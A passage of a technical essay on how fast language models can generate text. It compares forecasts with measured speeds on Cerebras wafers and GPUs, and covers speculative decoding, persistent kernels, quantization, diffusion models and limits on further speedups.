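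Steinhardt used the *k*<sup>2</sup> rule to forecast how fast language models would think in 2030. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* puts human thinking at 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute, which is about 1.6 times the reading speed used earlier. GPT-4 ran at almost exactly 500 tokens a minute in April 2023. The median forecast was that models in 2030 would be 5 times as fast as people, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. A user who paid five times as much per operation could get 125 times human speed instead of 5.

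Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate the speeds of GPUs and of Cerebras's two latest systems, CS-3 and CS-4.

| Forecast or system | Tokens per second per user | Multiple of 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| Median forecast for 2030 | 42 | 5 |
| Forecast for 2030 with *k* = 5 | 1,040 | 125 |
| Blackwell GPUs with a realistic number of users, 2026 | 100 | 12 |
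| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras, measured in 2026 | 981 | 118 |
| Leading models on CS-3, estimate | 2,000 | 240 |
| Leading models on CS-4, estimate | almost 4,000 | almost 480 |

Ordinary services had therefore passed the median forecast four years early, and the fastest had reached the speed that Steinhardt expected to be available only at a premium. The median was low partly because Steinhardt saw little practical benefit in going much beyond 5 times human speed. Since then, models have begun writing long chains of reasoning that no human reads, and Taneja and colleagues note that every delay in these chains adds to the user's wait.

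The premium speeds also came from a different method than Steinhardt expected. He expected operators to spread models over many underused GPUs, and thought *k*<sup>2</sup> could reach at least 100. Starting from 5 times human speed, that would mean 500 times human speed, or 0.24 milliseconds per pass. A model with 160 multiplications would have 1.5 microseconds for each, and the communication delay alone would take that long. Cerebras instead makes its chips very large, which avoids most exchanges between chips.

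### Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

Each Cerebras processor is a whole silicon wafer with 44 GB of SRAM. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains how the company would place Kimi K3 on these wafers. It rounds the model up to 3 trillion weights, which at 4 bits each take about 1.5 TB, or 16 GB for each of the 93 layers.

Each of the 24 layers with a growing KV cache gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB for the caches of different conversations. The other 69 layers need little extra memory, so they go two to a wafer and take up 35 wafers. The model therefore occupies 59 wafers, arranged as a pipeline. Only the vector for the current token travels between wafers, and each hop takes roughly 2 microseconds.

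A token passes through all 59 wafers before the next one can start. Counting the return to the first wafer, that makes 59 hops, or about 118 microseconds per pass. Even if the wafers did their own work instantly, a model writing one token per pass couldn't exceed about 8,500 tokens per second, or 1,600 times human reading speed. The limit is lower on slower links, for which Xie and colleagues give the delays:

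| Connection between wafers | Delay per hop | Total for 59 hops | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-3, through network switches | 5 microseconds | 295 microseconds | 3,400 |
| CS-4, through network switches | 3 microseconds | 177 microseconds | 5,600 |
| CS-4, direct links | 2 microseconds | 118 microseconds | 8,500 |

Chieng's layout is simplified, and in production Cerebras divides models into many more, smaller stages. The company advertises 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models of this size. At those speeds, 118 microseconds of hops would take up 12 to 24% of the time per token. Most of the remaining time must be spent on work within the wafers, where thousands of small circuits share the work of each layer and have to exchange results. Davies and colleagues assume that an all-reduce across a wafer takes at least 0.8 microseconds. Two of these per layer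 would add about 150 microseconds to K3's pass and lower the ceiling from 8,500 to about 3,700 tokens per second.

If each layer were split across several wafers, with two exchanges per layer at 2 microseconds each, K3 would spend 372 microseconds per pass on communication between wafers, three times as long as in the pipeline. Xie and colleagues conclude that pipeline parallelism is the only practical choice because of the delays and limited bandwidth between wafers.

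To write at ten thousand times human reading speed, K3 would have to finish a pass in 19 microseconds. With 59 hops per pass, each hop could take at most 0.32 microseconds, even if calculation took no time. Faster links are possible. Davies and colleagues cite a specialised computer, Anton, with a hop time of 0.05 microseconds, which would cut the total for 59 hops to about 3 microseconds. Denser memory would also help, since fitting twice as many layers on each wafer would cut the number of hops by about half.

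## Software that speeds up a model without changing its answers

The ceilings calculated so far assume that a model generates one token per pass. Software can often produce several tokens per pass, and it can also cut the time lost between GPU operations. Neither has to change the model's answers. Some methods reproduce the same text exactly, while others preserve only the probability of each possible answer. With the second kind, a particular answer may differ, but over many repeats of the same question each answer would appear as often as before.

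### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding makes writing more like reading a prompt. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe the procedure:

1. The draft model writes γ tokens (say, five) one after another. Software records the probability *q* that it gave each one.
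2. The large model runs once over the text and the draft. This gives its own probability *p* for each of the five tokens, along with a prediction for a sixth.
3. The software goes through the draft in order. It keeps a token if *p* is at least as large as *q*, and otherwise keeps it with probability *p*/*q*.
4. At the first rejection, the software throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model rated higher than the draft model did, in proportion to *p* − *q*. If it rejects nothing, it adds a sixth token from the large model's prediction.

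Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the large model gives each 50%. The software keeps every "dog" and five out of six "cats". It rejects the remaining 10% of drafts and replaces them with "dog", so both words end up at 50%. In general, if the large model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gives it *q*, the token comes out with probability min(*p*, *q*) from accepted drafts and *p* − min(*p*, *q*) from replacements, for a total of *p*. This holds for any draft model, so a bad one makes generation slower without reducing the quality of the text. If the software always chooses the most probable token instead of sampling, the text is identical to what the large model would write alone.

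With a single user, checking six positions takes little longer than writing one token, because the GPU reads each weight only once and does the extra arithmetic on circuits that would otherwise be idle. In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a 38-token sentence in 9 passes.

### How many tokens a pass yields

Let α be the average probability that the software accepts a drafted token, and assume that it is the same at every position. A pass always yields one token. It yields a second if the first guess is right (probability α), a third if the first two are right (α<sup>2</sup>), and so on:

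*expected tokens per pass = 1 + α + α<sup>2</sup> + … + α<sup>γ</sup> = (1 − α<sup>γ+1</sup>) / (1 − α)*

With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this gives (1 − 0.262) / 0.2, or about 3.7 tokens per pass.

Drafting also takes time. If the draft model needs a fraction *c* of the large model's time for each guess, a round takes 1 + γ*c* times as long as an ordinary pass, so

*speedup = (1 − α<sup>γ+1</sup>) / ((1 − α)(1 + γc))*

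With *c* = 0.05, five guesses lengthen each round by a quarter, and the speedup falls from 3.7 to 2.95. Longer drafts don't help much, because the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 5 when α is 0.8.

| Acceptance rate α | Tokens per pass, 5 guesses | Tokens per pass, 15 guesses | Ceiling for any draft length | Speedup with 5 guesses, *c* = 0.05 | Speedup with 15 guesses, *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
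| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5 | 2.95 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 10 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 5.9 | 14.9 | 100 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Speculative decoding alone could make a model a hundred times faster only if the draft model matched the large model's output more than 99% of the time and took almost no time to run, in which case there would be little need for the large model.

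Leviathan and colleagues tested the trade-off on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, translating English into German. A draft model with 77 million weights had an acceptance rate of 75% and made translation 3.4 times faster. A draft model with 800 million weights had an acceptance rate of 82% but made translation only 1.7 times faster, because each of its guesses took 11% as long as a pass through the large model.

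### Which text speeds up most

Drafts work best on predictable text. A small model can guess the end of a stock phrase, a closing bracket or an equation copied from the line above. It is much less likely to guess the idea that solves a hard problem, since a model that could do so reliably could solve the problem alone. The slow stretches take up most of the total time. If the model produces half the tokens at six per pass and the other half at two, the average is three per pass, not four.

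Software can draft a tree of alternatives instead of a single sequence, but trees grow quickly. If every next token is equally likely to be either of two words, covering all the possibilities five tokens ahead takes 62 candidates, and ten tokens ahead takes 2,046. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, proved a general version of this result. The expected number of tokens per pass grows at most logarithmically with the number of candidates the large model can check at once, and the limit is lower when the model's next token is more uncertain. Their proof assumes that the drafter knows the large model's probabilities exactly, that drafting takes no time, and that the uncertainty doesn't depend on the context. They admit that the last assumption is unrealistic for language.

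Measured speedups vary by task, and harder tasks don't always gain less. In *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B ran 4.6 times faster on programming problems, 4.0 times faster on competition mathematics and 3.0 times faster in conversation. Mathematics probably does well because worked solutions keep repeating symbols and equations. Harder mathematics problems gained less, however. With random sampling, the related Qwen3-8B ran 4.8 times faster on MATH-500 but only 3.6 times faster on the 2025 AIME. Long reasoning also gained less than short solutions. When the model always chose the most probable token, the speedup on MATH-500 was 6.1 times with thinking mode off and 4.6 times with it on.

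### Better drafts

Many recent models come with their own drafters, called multi-token prediction (MTP) heads. These small extra modules use the vector the large model has just computed to predict tokens beyond the next one, so they don't have to process the text from scratch as a separate draft model would. The EAGLE family of drafters also uses the large model's internal vectors. EAGLE-3 has only one layer because it drafts tokens one after another, and a deeper network would take too long.

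Chen and colleagues' DFlash uses a small diffusion model to draft a block of up to 16 tokens at once. Drafting time barely depends on the length of the block, so the drafter can use five layers and still be faster than EAGLE-3's. Diffusion models tend to write worse text than ordinary ones, but the large model checks every token, so this doesn't lower the quality of the output. On Qwen3-8B, DFlash was about two and a half times as fast as EAGLE-3, though part of that gap may come from the EAGLE-3 drafter, which another group had trained. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the official EAGLE-3 drafter and the same training data for both methods, DFlash was 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as generating one token at a time, compared with 1.8 to 2.0 times for EAGLE-3.

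*Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, November 2026) introduces DICE, a method that draws the acceptance rule's random numbers before drafting starts and uses them to guide the draft. Suppose the draft model gives a token a probability of 50%. If the random number for that position is 0.1, the token is accepted if the large model gives it at least 5%, so it makes sense to draft further along that path. If the number is 0.9, the token needs at least 45%, and the drafter should prepare alternatives. DICE works with existing drafters and leaves the output distribution unchanged. Pankratov and Alistarh's limit does not apply to it, because that limit treats the outcome of the sampling as unknown during drafting.

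The following measurements are for one request at a time. The tests and GPUs differ, so the speedups are only roughly comparable.

| Drafting method | Model | Test | GPU type | Tokens per second without drafting | With drafting | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTP | Qwen3.8-27B | Spec-Bench (mixed tasks) | H200 | 136 | 300 | 2.2 |
| EAGLE-4 | Qwen3.8-27B | Spec-Bench | H200 | 127 | 405 | 3.2 |
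| EAGLE-4 with DICE | Qwen3.8-27B | Spec-Bench | H200 | 127 | 452 | 3.6 |
| EAGLE-4 with DICE | Nemotron-3.5-120B | Spec-Bench | H200 | 129 | 404 | 3.1 |
| DFlash | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | B200 | 230 | 1,175 | 5.1 |
| DFlash | Qwen3-8B | HumanEval (programming) | B200 | 229 | 955 | 4.2 |

Drafting can also overlap with checking. While the large model checks one draft, other GPUs prepare the next draft for each of the most likely outcomes of that check. Zeng and Zanette found that this made Llama 3.1 70B write 2.4 times as fast as it ordinarily does. When DICE was used to choose which outcomes to prepare for, a suitable draft was ready 78% of the time instead of 60%, and the speedup rose to 2.7 times.

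### What checking costs

Speculative decoding relies on idle arithmetic circuits, and a busy service has fewer of them. DFlash's speedup for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 fell from 5.1 times with one request to 2.8 times with 32 at once. With 32 requests, EAGLE-3 using 60 candidates per check slowed Llama 3.1 8B to 50 to 60% of its normal speed. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), Meta's engineers report speedups of 1.4 to 2.0 times for large batches.

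Checking the drafts takes most of the time. *DScale* (2026) reports that, with 16 requests on an A100, the large model's checks took 83% of DFlash's GPU time and drafting took 11%, so even a drafter that took no time would make the system only about 12% faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Speculative Decoding* that checking takes most of the time in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and that real speedups fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

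Mixtures of experts gain less from drafting even with a single user, because drafted tokens, like batched conversations, use different experts. If Kimi K2.6 chose its experts at random, checking eight tokens would mean reading about 60 experts per layer, instead of the 8 used for one token. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, but the extra reading may explain why Chen and colleagues measured smaller speedups on these models. With eight requests at once, DFlash produced slightly more than seven tokens per pass on MATH-500 for both Qwen3.5-9B, which uses all its weights for every token, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. The first became 3.5 times faster, and the second only 2.4 times faster.

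### Thousands of small programs

A GPU normally runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each performing one or a few operations. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) explains that ordinary software runs thousands of kernels one after another. Each kernel has to start up, wait for others to finish, and write its results to HBM, and the next kernel then has to read them back.

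If a pass uses 2,000 kernels and loses one microsecond at each boundary, the gaps add up to 2 milliseconds. That limits the model to 500 passes per second even if the kernels take no time. With a large batch, each kernel runs long enough that the gaps add little to the total time, but with a batch of one, the gaps can take longer than the work.

Engineers have three main ways to reduce this overhead. They can record the sequence of launches once, as what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single command. This reduces launch time, but the kernels remain separate and the chip still loses its intermediate results between them. Engineers can also fuse neighbouring kernels, so that one program performs several operations and keeps the data on the chip. The third way is a persistent kernel, which fuses all the operations into a single program that stays on the GPU and generates token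 after token.

TileRT, a program for running language models on NVIDIA GPUs, takes the last approach. Before the model starts, TileRT compiles the whole writing phase into one persistent kernel and divides the work into small tiles. Separate groups of threads fetch data, calculate and communicate with other GPUs at the same time, so the weights for the next tile load while the chip processes the current one. Whole GPUs can also specialise. In the attention layers of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, one GPU selects which earlier tokens to look at while the other seven compute the attention. These techniques change when and where each calculation happens, but not what the model calculates, apart from possible differences in rounding.

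SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measured TileRT in August 2026 for its public benchmark, InferenceX. Shan and colleagues report these results for GLM-5.1, which has 744 billion weights. TileRT ran on eight B200 GPUs with a batch size of one.

| Software and precision | Tokens per second per user, 1,000-token prompt | 8,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TileRT, 8-bit | 494 | 340 |
| Best ordinary software, 8-bit | 136 | 114 |
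| Best ordinary software, 4-bit | 256 | 181 |

At the same precision, TileRT was 3.0 to 3.6 times as fast as the best ordinary software. It was also 1.9 times as fast as systems that had only half as many bytes of weights to read. The 181 tokens per second came from NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a much larger machine with 72 linked GPUs, and that system also used MTP.

TileRT compares less well on cost because it serves only one request at a time on each eight-GPU server. A GB300 system handling 12 requests at once gave each user 154 tokens per second and processed about 50% more tokens in total per GPU than TileRT. TileRT also needs new engineering for every model design. In July it supported only the GLM-5 family and DeepSeek-V3.2, for which TileRT's developers report up to 600 tokens per second.

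### A trillion weights at 1,000 tokens per second

In June 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi announced a faster version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion weights for each token. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second, with peaks of about 1,200, on one server with eight ordinary GPUs. Approved customers could use it for two weeks, paying three times the normal price for about ten times the speed.

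Xiaomi combined three methods. DFlash, with blocks of eight tokens, and TileRT are exact. The third method can change the model's answers, because it stores the experts' weights in 4 bits instead of 8. Xiaomi trained the model further to compensate and kept the rest of it at its original precision. A copy of Xiaomi's model card, dshive's *MiMo V2.5 Pro FP4 DFlash*, lists scores before and after the change to 4 bits. The score fell from 78.9 to 77.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but rose from 57.2 to 58.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It fell by one point on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and rose by four on Claw-Eval, a test of AI agents. These differences don't suggest a consistent loss of ability, but five scores are too few to rule out a small one.

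Halving the number of bits can at most double the speed of a system limited by memory bandwidth, so the remaining fivefold gain must come from the exact methods or from serving fewer users at once. TileRT's *Two Leaps to 1000 Tokens/s on a 1T-Parameter Model* credits the persistent kernel with raising speeds from dozens of tokens per second to hundreds, and credits joint work on the model and the software with the step to 1,000.

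The speed also depends on what the model writes. Xiaomi gives an average of 6.30 tokens per pass for coding, but the model card shows that this figure is for web development, which involves a lot of standard code. If the model writes web pages at 1,000 tokens per second and every pass takes the same time, its speeds on other tasks would be as follows.

| Test | Tokens per pass | Implied tokens per second |
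|---|---|---|
| Web development | 6.30 | 1,000 |
| MATH-500 | 5.56 | 880 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 4.54 | 720 |
| SWE-Bench (faults in real software) | 4.29 | 680 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.18 | 500 |

Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, has reached a similar speed. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* reports that Artificial Analysis measured over 1,000 tokens per second on eight B200s. NVIDIA's engineers used 8-bit weights, fused kernels and an EAGLE-3 drafter, which together made the model four times faster than NVIDIA's previous best on the same generation of GPUs. Meta's engineers had reached about 250 tokens per second for this model on eight of the older H100s.

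### How much headroom remains

GLM-5.1 has about 42 GB of active weights at 8 bits, so memory bandwidth limits eight B200s to about 1,520 passes per second. TileRT generates 494 tokens per second, which would be a third of that limit if each pass produced one token. With MTP, however, GLM-5.1 averages 3.2 tokens per pass on TileRT, according to vLLM (2026). At that rate, 494 tokens per second takes only 154 passes, a tenth of the limit.

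Xiaomi's system is also far from the limit. At 1,000 tokens per second and 6.30 tokens per pass, each round of drafting and checking takes 6.3 milliseconds. If the GPUs are B200s and every active weight is stored in 4 bits, reading the 21 GB needed for one token would take 0.33 milliseconds. Checking eight tokens means reading more. In the worst case, where no two tokens share any weights, reading the required 168 GB would take 2.6 milliseconds.

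If GPUs exchange data twice in each of the model's 70 layers, and each exchange takes the minimum of 1.4 microseconds that Shen and colleagues calculated, communication would add about 0.2 milliseconds. A perfect implementation would therefore finish a round in 0.5 to 2.8 milliseconds, 2 to 12 times faster than Xiaomi's. It would generate about 2,200 to 12,000 tokens per second on web development, and half as many in conversation.

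Getting close to these figures will be hard. Shan and colleagues note that memory bandwidth grows with each generation of GPUs, but the delay before the first byte arrives hasn't improved. Even 12,000 tokens per second, about 2,300 times human reading speed, is less than a quarter of the 53,000 needed to match Bostrom's example of a brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed.

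## Changing the model so that it needs fewer or cheaper steps

Developers can also speed up a model by changing what it computes, though this usually makes its answers somewhat worse. The time to an answer is the number of sequential passes multiplied by the time per pass, plus waiting time. Storing weights in fewer bits or removing layers shortens each pass, while writing several tokens at once or reasoning more briefly reduces the number of passes. None of these changes affects the waiting time.

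### Cheaper passes

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 (about 4.5 with scaling factors) lets a GPU read the same weights 3.6 times faster. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. With 16-bit weights, the model answered 12,047 of 15,461 test questions correctly. With 4-bit weights from GPTQ, a standard conversion method, it kept 98.84% of that score. Converting the weights in a different order reproduced the original numbers more closely, but the model kept only 96.28% of its score.

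The KV cache can shrink too. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) stored it in 4 bits for GLM-4.7, a model with 355 billion weights, and lost at most 0.4 points on average. An existing 4-bit method lost up to 8.5 points on other models, with sharp drops on tasks that required finding information in long texts.

Small errors can also add up over a long chain of thought, as *ReSET* (2026) notes. One result is that the model writes more. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that even a modest increase in length can cancel the time saved. If quantization makes each pass 1.5 times faster but the chain grows by half, the answer arrives no sooner. In an extreme example from *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, quantized to 3 bits per weight, reached the correct intermediate result on a maths problem. It then kept writing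 words like "wait" and "but", tried other approaches, and never finished.

Developers made that model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Its weights take up about 3 GB at 16 bits, so an H100 could read them about a thousand times a second. The small model is less capable than the larger one, and the gap is generally wider on hard problems. Developers can also distil a slow procedure into a faster one without shrinking the model, as Google did with DiffusionGemma.

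Another option is to use only some of the weights for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, the mixture-of-experts model from which DiffusionGemma was made, uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion weights per token. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives Gemma 4's speed as 204 tokens per second on one H100 with 8-bit weights. If the model had to read every weight for every token, memory bandwidth would limit it to 133 tokens per second. Reading only the active weights would allow 880, so most of the time goes on work other than reading weights. Google trained the model this way from the start, so there is no version that uses all the weights for every token to show how much quality is lost by using fewer.

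Belcak and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Fast Feedforward Networks*, split the neurons of a feed-forward layer into small groups and placed them at the leaves of a binary tree, so that ten yes-or-no decisions pick one group out of 1,024. Their layers ran up to 220 times faster than ordinary ones. Image models that used 1% of each layer's neurons kept 94.2% of their performance. This speedup applies only to the feed-forward part of the model. If that part takes two thirds of a pass, making it instantaneous would make the whole pass only three times faster. The ten decisions also have to happen in order, which adds a few steps to the critical path.

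Linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with a state of fixed size, which helps only when the text is long. If Kimi K2.6 used it in 74% of its layers, as Kimi K3 does, the data read per pass at the full context of 262,144 tokens would fall from 34.4 GB to about 21 GB. The maximum speed on four B200s would then rise from 870 to about 1,450 tokens per second. With a context of only 1,000 tokens, the maximum speed would hardly change.

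The fixed state is sensitive to rounding because the model updates it with every token and carries the errors forward. *STEPQuant* (2026) stored the state of a Kimi model at a uniform 4-bit precision. The model then wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved almost none of them. A method that gave more precision to the parts where errors mattered most kept answers near their normal length and preserved accuracy.

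### Fewer layers in sequence

Exchanges between chips are enough on their own to limit Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, to about 4,400 tokens per second. A model with 40 layers, each 1.4 times as wide, would have about the same number of weights but half as many exchanges, which would raise the limit to 8,900.

Designers can get the same gain by running the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer side by side and adding their outputs, so that each layer needs one exchange instead of two. Using both methods would raise the limit to about 17,800 if calculation and memory reads took no time.

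A shallower model can do less in one pass, as He and colleagues showed with their rotation task, so it might have to write more tokens, which would use up some of the time it saved. Side-by-side layers probably limit the model less, since the only restriction is that the feed-forward part can't use the attention output from its own layer until the next one.

Early exit skips the remaining layers when the model can already predict the next token with high confidence. If half of all tokens need only half the layers, the average pass is a quarter shorter and the model runs 1.33 times as fast. Later tokens still need keys and values from the skipped layers, so the software has to calculate or approximate them. Most tokens that can exit early are also ones that a draft model would predict correctly, so early exit adds less to a system that already uses speculative decoding.

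### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models save time by needing fewer passes. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main designs. In masked diffusion, developers hide a random share of the tokens in each training text and train the model to fill them in. To write, the model starts from a fully hidden text, fills in the tokens it is most confident about, and repeats. In uniform-state diffusion, the model starts from random tokens and can revise any of them in every round.

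Most current systems write in blocks. The model refines a block of 16 to 256 tokens until it is finished, stores its keys and values, and moves on to the next one.

The main difficulty is that the model picks each new token in a round independently of the others. If "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely, for example, it will write "she sell" or "they sells" half the time. More rounds give it a chance to correct such mistakes but take more time.

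DiffusionGemma, a uniform-state model, usually finishes 256 tokens in about 12 rounds. It generates 19.7 tokens per pass, counting the extra pass that stores each finished block. Each pass takes 2.8 times as long as one of Gemma 4's, so DiffusionGemma is about seven times as fast (19.7 ÷ 2.8). It is still nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 with its own drafter.

Most of the extra time per pass comes from reading more experts. A single token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, while a block of 256 tokens uses about 84. The feed-forward part takes 4.3 times as long for the block as for one token. If every token used all the weights, as in older models, it would take less than twice as long.

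The report's averages for seven tests of mathematics, science and programming show what is lost in exchange for the speed. The times below are the average number of tokens divided by the average speed. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma ran on one H100 with no other users. Google timed Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the company Inception, through Inception's public service.

| Model and setting | Average score | Tokens per answer | Tokens per second | Seconds per answer |
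|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 with drafter, thinking | 89.3 | 7,207 | 303 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 4 with drafter, no thinking | 83.9 | 1,816 | 303 | 6.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time, thinking | 86.3 | 5,184 | 204 | 25.4 |
| DiffusionGemma, thinking | 80.8 | 4,001 | 1,479 | 2.7 |
| DiffusionGemma, no thinking | 72.6 | 829 | 1,512 | 0.5 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 86.4 | 3,882 | 600 | 6.5 |
| Mercury 2, medium effort | 81.4 | 1,222 | 547 | 2.2 |

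With thinking on, DiffusionGemma answered almost nine times faster than Gemma 4, partly because it wrote less, but scored 8.5 points lower. Generating one token at a time with the same DiffusionGemma weights recovers 5.5 of those points, so most of the loss comes from generating tokens in parallel. The gap was small on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (96.3 against Gemma 4's 96.7), but large on the 2026 AIME (69.1 against 88.3).

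Gemma 4 with thinking turned off is a fairer comparison. It scored three points higher than DiffusionGemma with thinking on and took a little over twice as long. For someone who would accept a score in the low eighties, diffusion is therefore about twice as fast on these tests, rather than five or nine times as fast.

In *DiffusionGemma*, Google's O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) recommend the ordinary Gemma 4 when quality matters most. They note that diffusion can cost more in a busy data centre, where batching already keeps the arithmetic circuits occupied. On one H100, the ordinary model produces more text in total than the diffusion model once the chip handles about 32 requests at a time.

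DiffusionGemma stops refining a block once its confidence is high enough, so harder problems take more rounds. It averaged 9 rounds per block on GSM8K but 17 on Codeforces, a set of contest programming problems, where its speed fell to 950 tokens per second. Fine-tuning the model on Sudoku cut the rounds it used per block on those puzzles from about 41 to about 11, and raised the share it solved from zero to 84%.

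Much of the model's speed comes from distillation. Google trained it to reproduce in a few rounds what it could already write in many, while also rewarding correct answers. This raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20 and the average score on two hard tests by ten points.

A diffusion model can also serve as a drafter. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that can write by diffusion, write one token at a time, or draft by diffusion and check its own drafts one token at a time.

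### Shorter, hidden and parallel reasoning

The simplest way to reduce the number of passes is for the model to write less. With thinking turned off, DiffusionGemma answered three to nine times faster on the following tests.

| Test | Score with thinking | Score without | Seconds with thinking | Seconds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 96.3 | 95.8 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5 | 92.7 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
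| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 73.2 | 64.6 | 4.68 | 0.55 |
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 50.8 | 4.72 | 0.98 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 54.3 | 66.0 | 2.35 | 0.38 |

On easy problems, most of the reasoning was unnecessary, and on questions with images it made the answers worse. On the AIME, however, leaving out the reasoning lowered the score by 18 points. Training can also shorten the reasoning without removing it. Google's distillation nearly halved the length of DiffusionGemma's output, although similar training often makes ordinary models write more. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* acknowledges that longer reasoning would probably have made the model more capable.

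A model could also reason in internal vectors instead of words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 262,000 carries at most 18 bits of information to the next pass, while the vector used to choose it contains thousands of numbers. If the model passed on the vector instead, each pass might accomplish more. DiffusionGemma already does something similar between the rounds of a block, and Kuleshov and colleagues write that this greatly improves both quality and speed.

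This method reduces the number of steps, but they must still run one after another because each vector depends on the one before. People could also no longer check a model's reasoning by reading it.

Running several branches of reasoning at once can save time when a short attempt has a reasonable chance of success and the software can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>). But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. If the problem needs a long chain of dependent steps, every short attempt may fail, as in the experiments on voting among short chains.

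### From 1,500 milliseconds to 10

The writer Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that combining many such changes could make language models far faster. A 70-billion-weight Llama model on Cerebras hardware finished a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds, writing 1,500 tokens per second. Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" if the same task could take 10 milliseconds, or 150 times less. Five independent changes that each made the model 2.7 times faster would be enough.

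Several of Gwern's suggestions would reduce the number of passes. A programming language designed for AI could have a huge standard library and very terse code, and a larger vocabulary would let the model write more with each token. Developers could also prune the model's reasoning and train it to do the remaining reasoning in vectors. Other suggestions would make each pass faster: quantization, distillation, early exit, fusing several layers into one wide layer, or dropping attention layers. The rest are hardware changes, including faster clocks and chips with the model's weights built into the circuits.

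The speedup from fewer passes multiplies with the speedup from faster passes. If the model wrote half as many tokens and produced five per pass, and each pass took as long as before, the task would take 150 milliseconds. Each pass would then have to be 15 times faster for the task to take 10 milliseconds.

Speedups to different parts of the same pass don't multiply in this way. At the wafer bandwidth that Davies and colleagues assume, reading Llama's 140 GB of 16-bit weights takes about 62 microseconds, but at 1,500 tokens per second the system spends 667 microseconds on each token. Even if reading the weights took no time, the model would be only 10% faster. Quantization can triple the speed of a GPU that spends most of its time reading weights, but it would do little for Gwern's example unless it also let the model run on fewer wafers.

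Some of the savings also overlap. Sparse models save time by reading only a few experts per token, but writing 256 tokens at once requires reading most of the experts anyway. Diffusion and speculative decoding both use idle arithmetic circuits to process extra tokens, so their speedups don't multiply either. A terse programming language would remove the brackets and stock phrases that are easiest to write in parallel, so the remaining tokens would be harder to write that way.

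Other changes make a model faster but less capable. If five changes each kept 97% of the model's score and the losses compounded, it would keep 86%, and the results for DiffusionGemma suggest that scores would fall most on hard problems. Gwern expects that ten small, fast models running in parallel could match a model ten times larger if another model picked the best answer and the ten attempts were diverse.

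DiffusionGemma's results on HumanEval give a rough test of the 10-millisecond figure. Without thinking, the model solved 92.7% of the problems and took an average of 0.15 seconds, or about 14 passes, to write each program. Doing this in 10 milliseconds would leave 0.7 milliseconds per pass. Eight B200s could read all of the model's weights in 0.4 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth doesn't rule it out. But the software would have to be much faster, because picking the tokens at the end of each pass currently takes 3 milliseconds on an H100.

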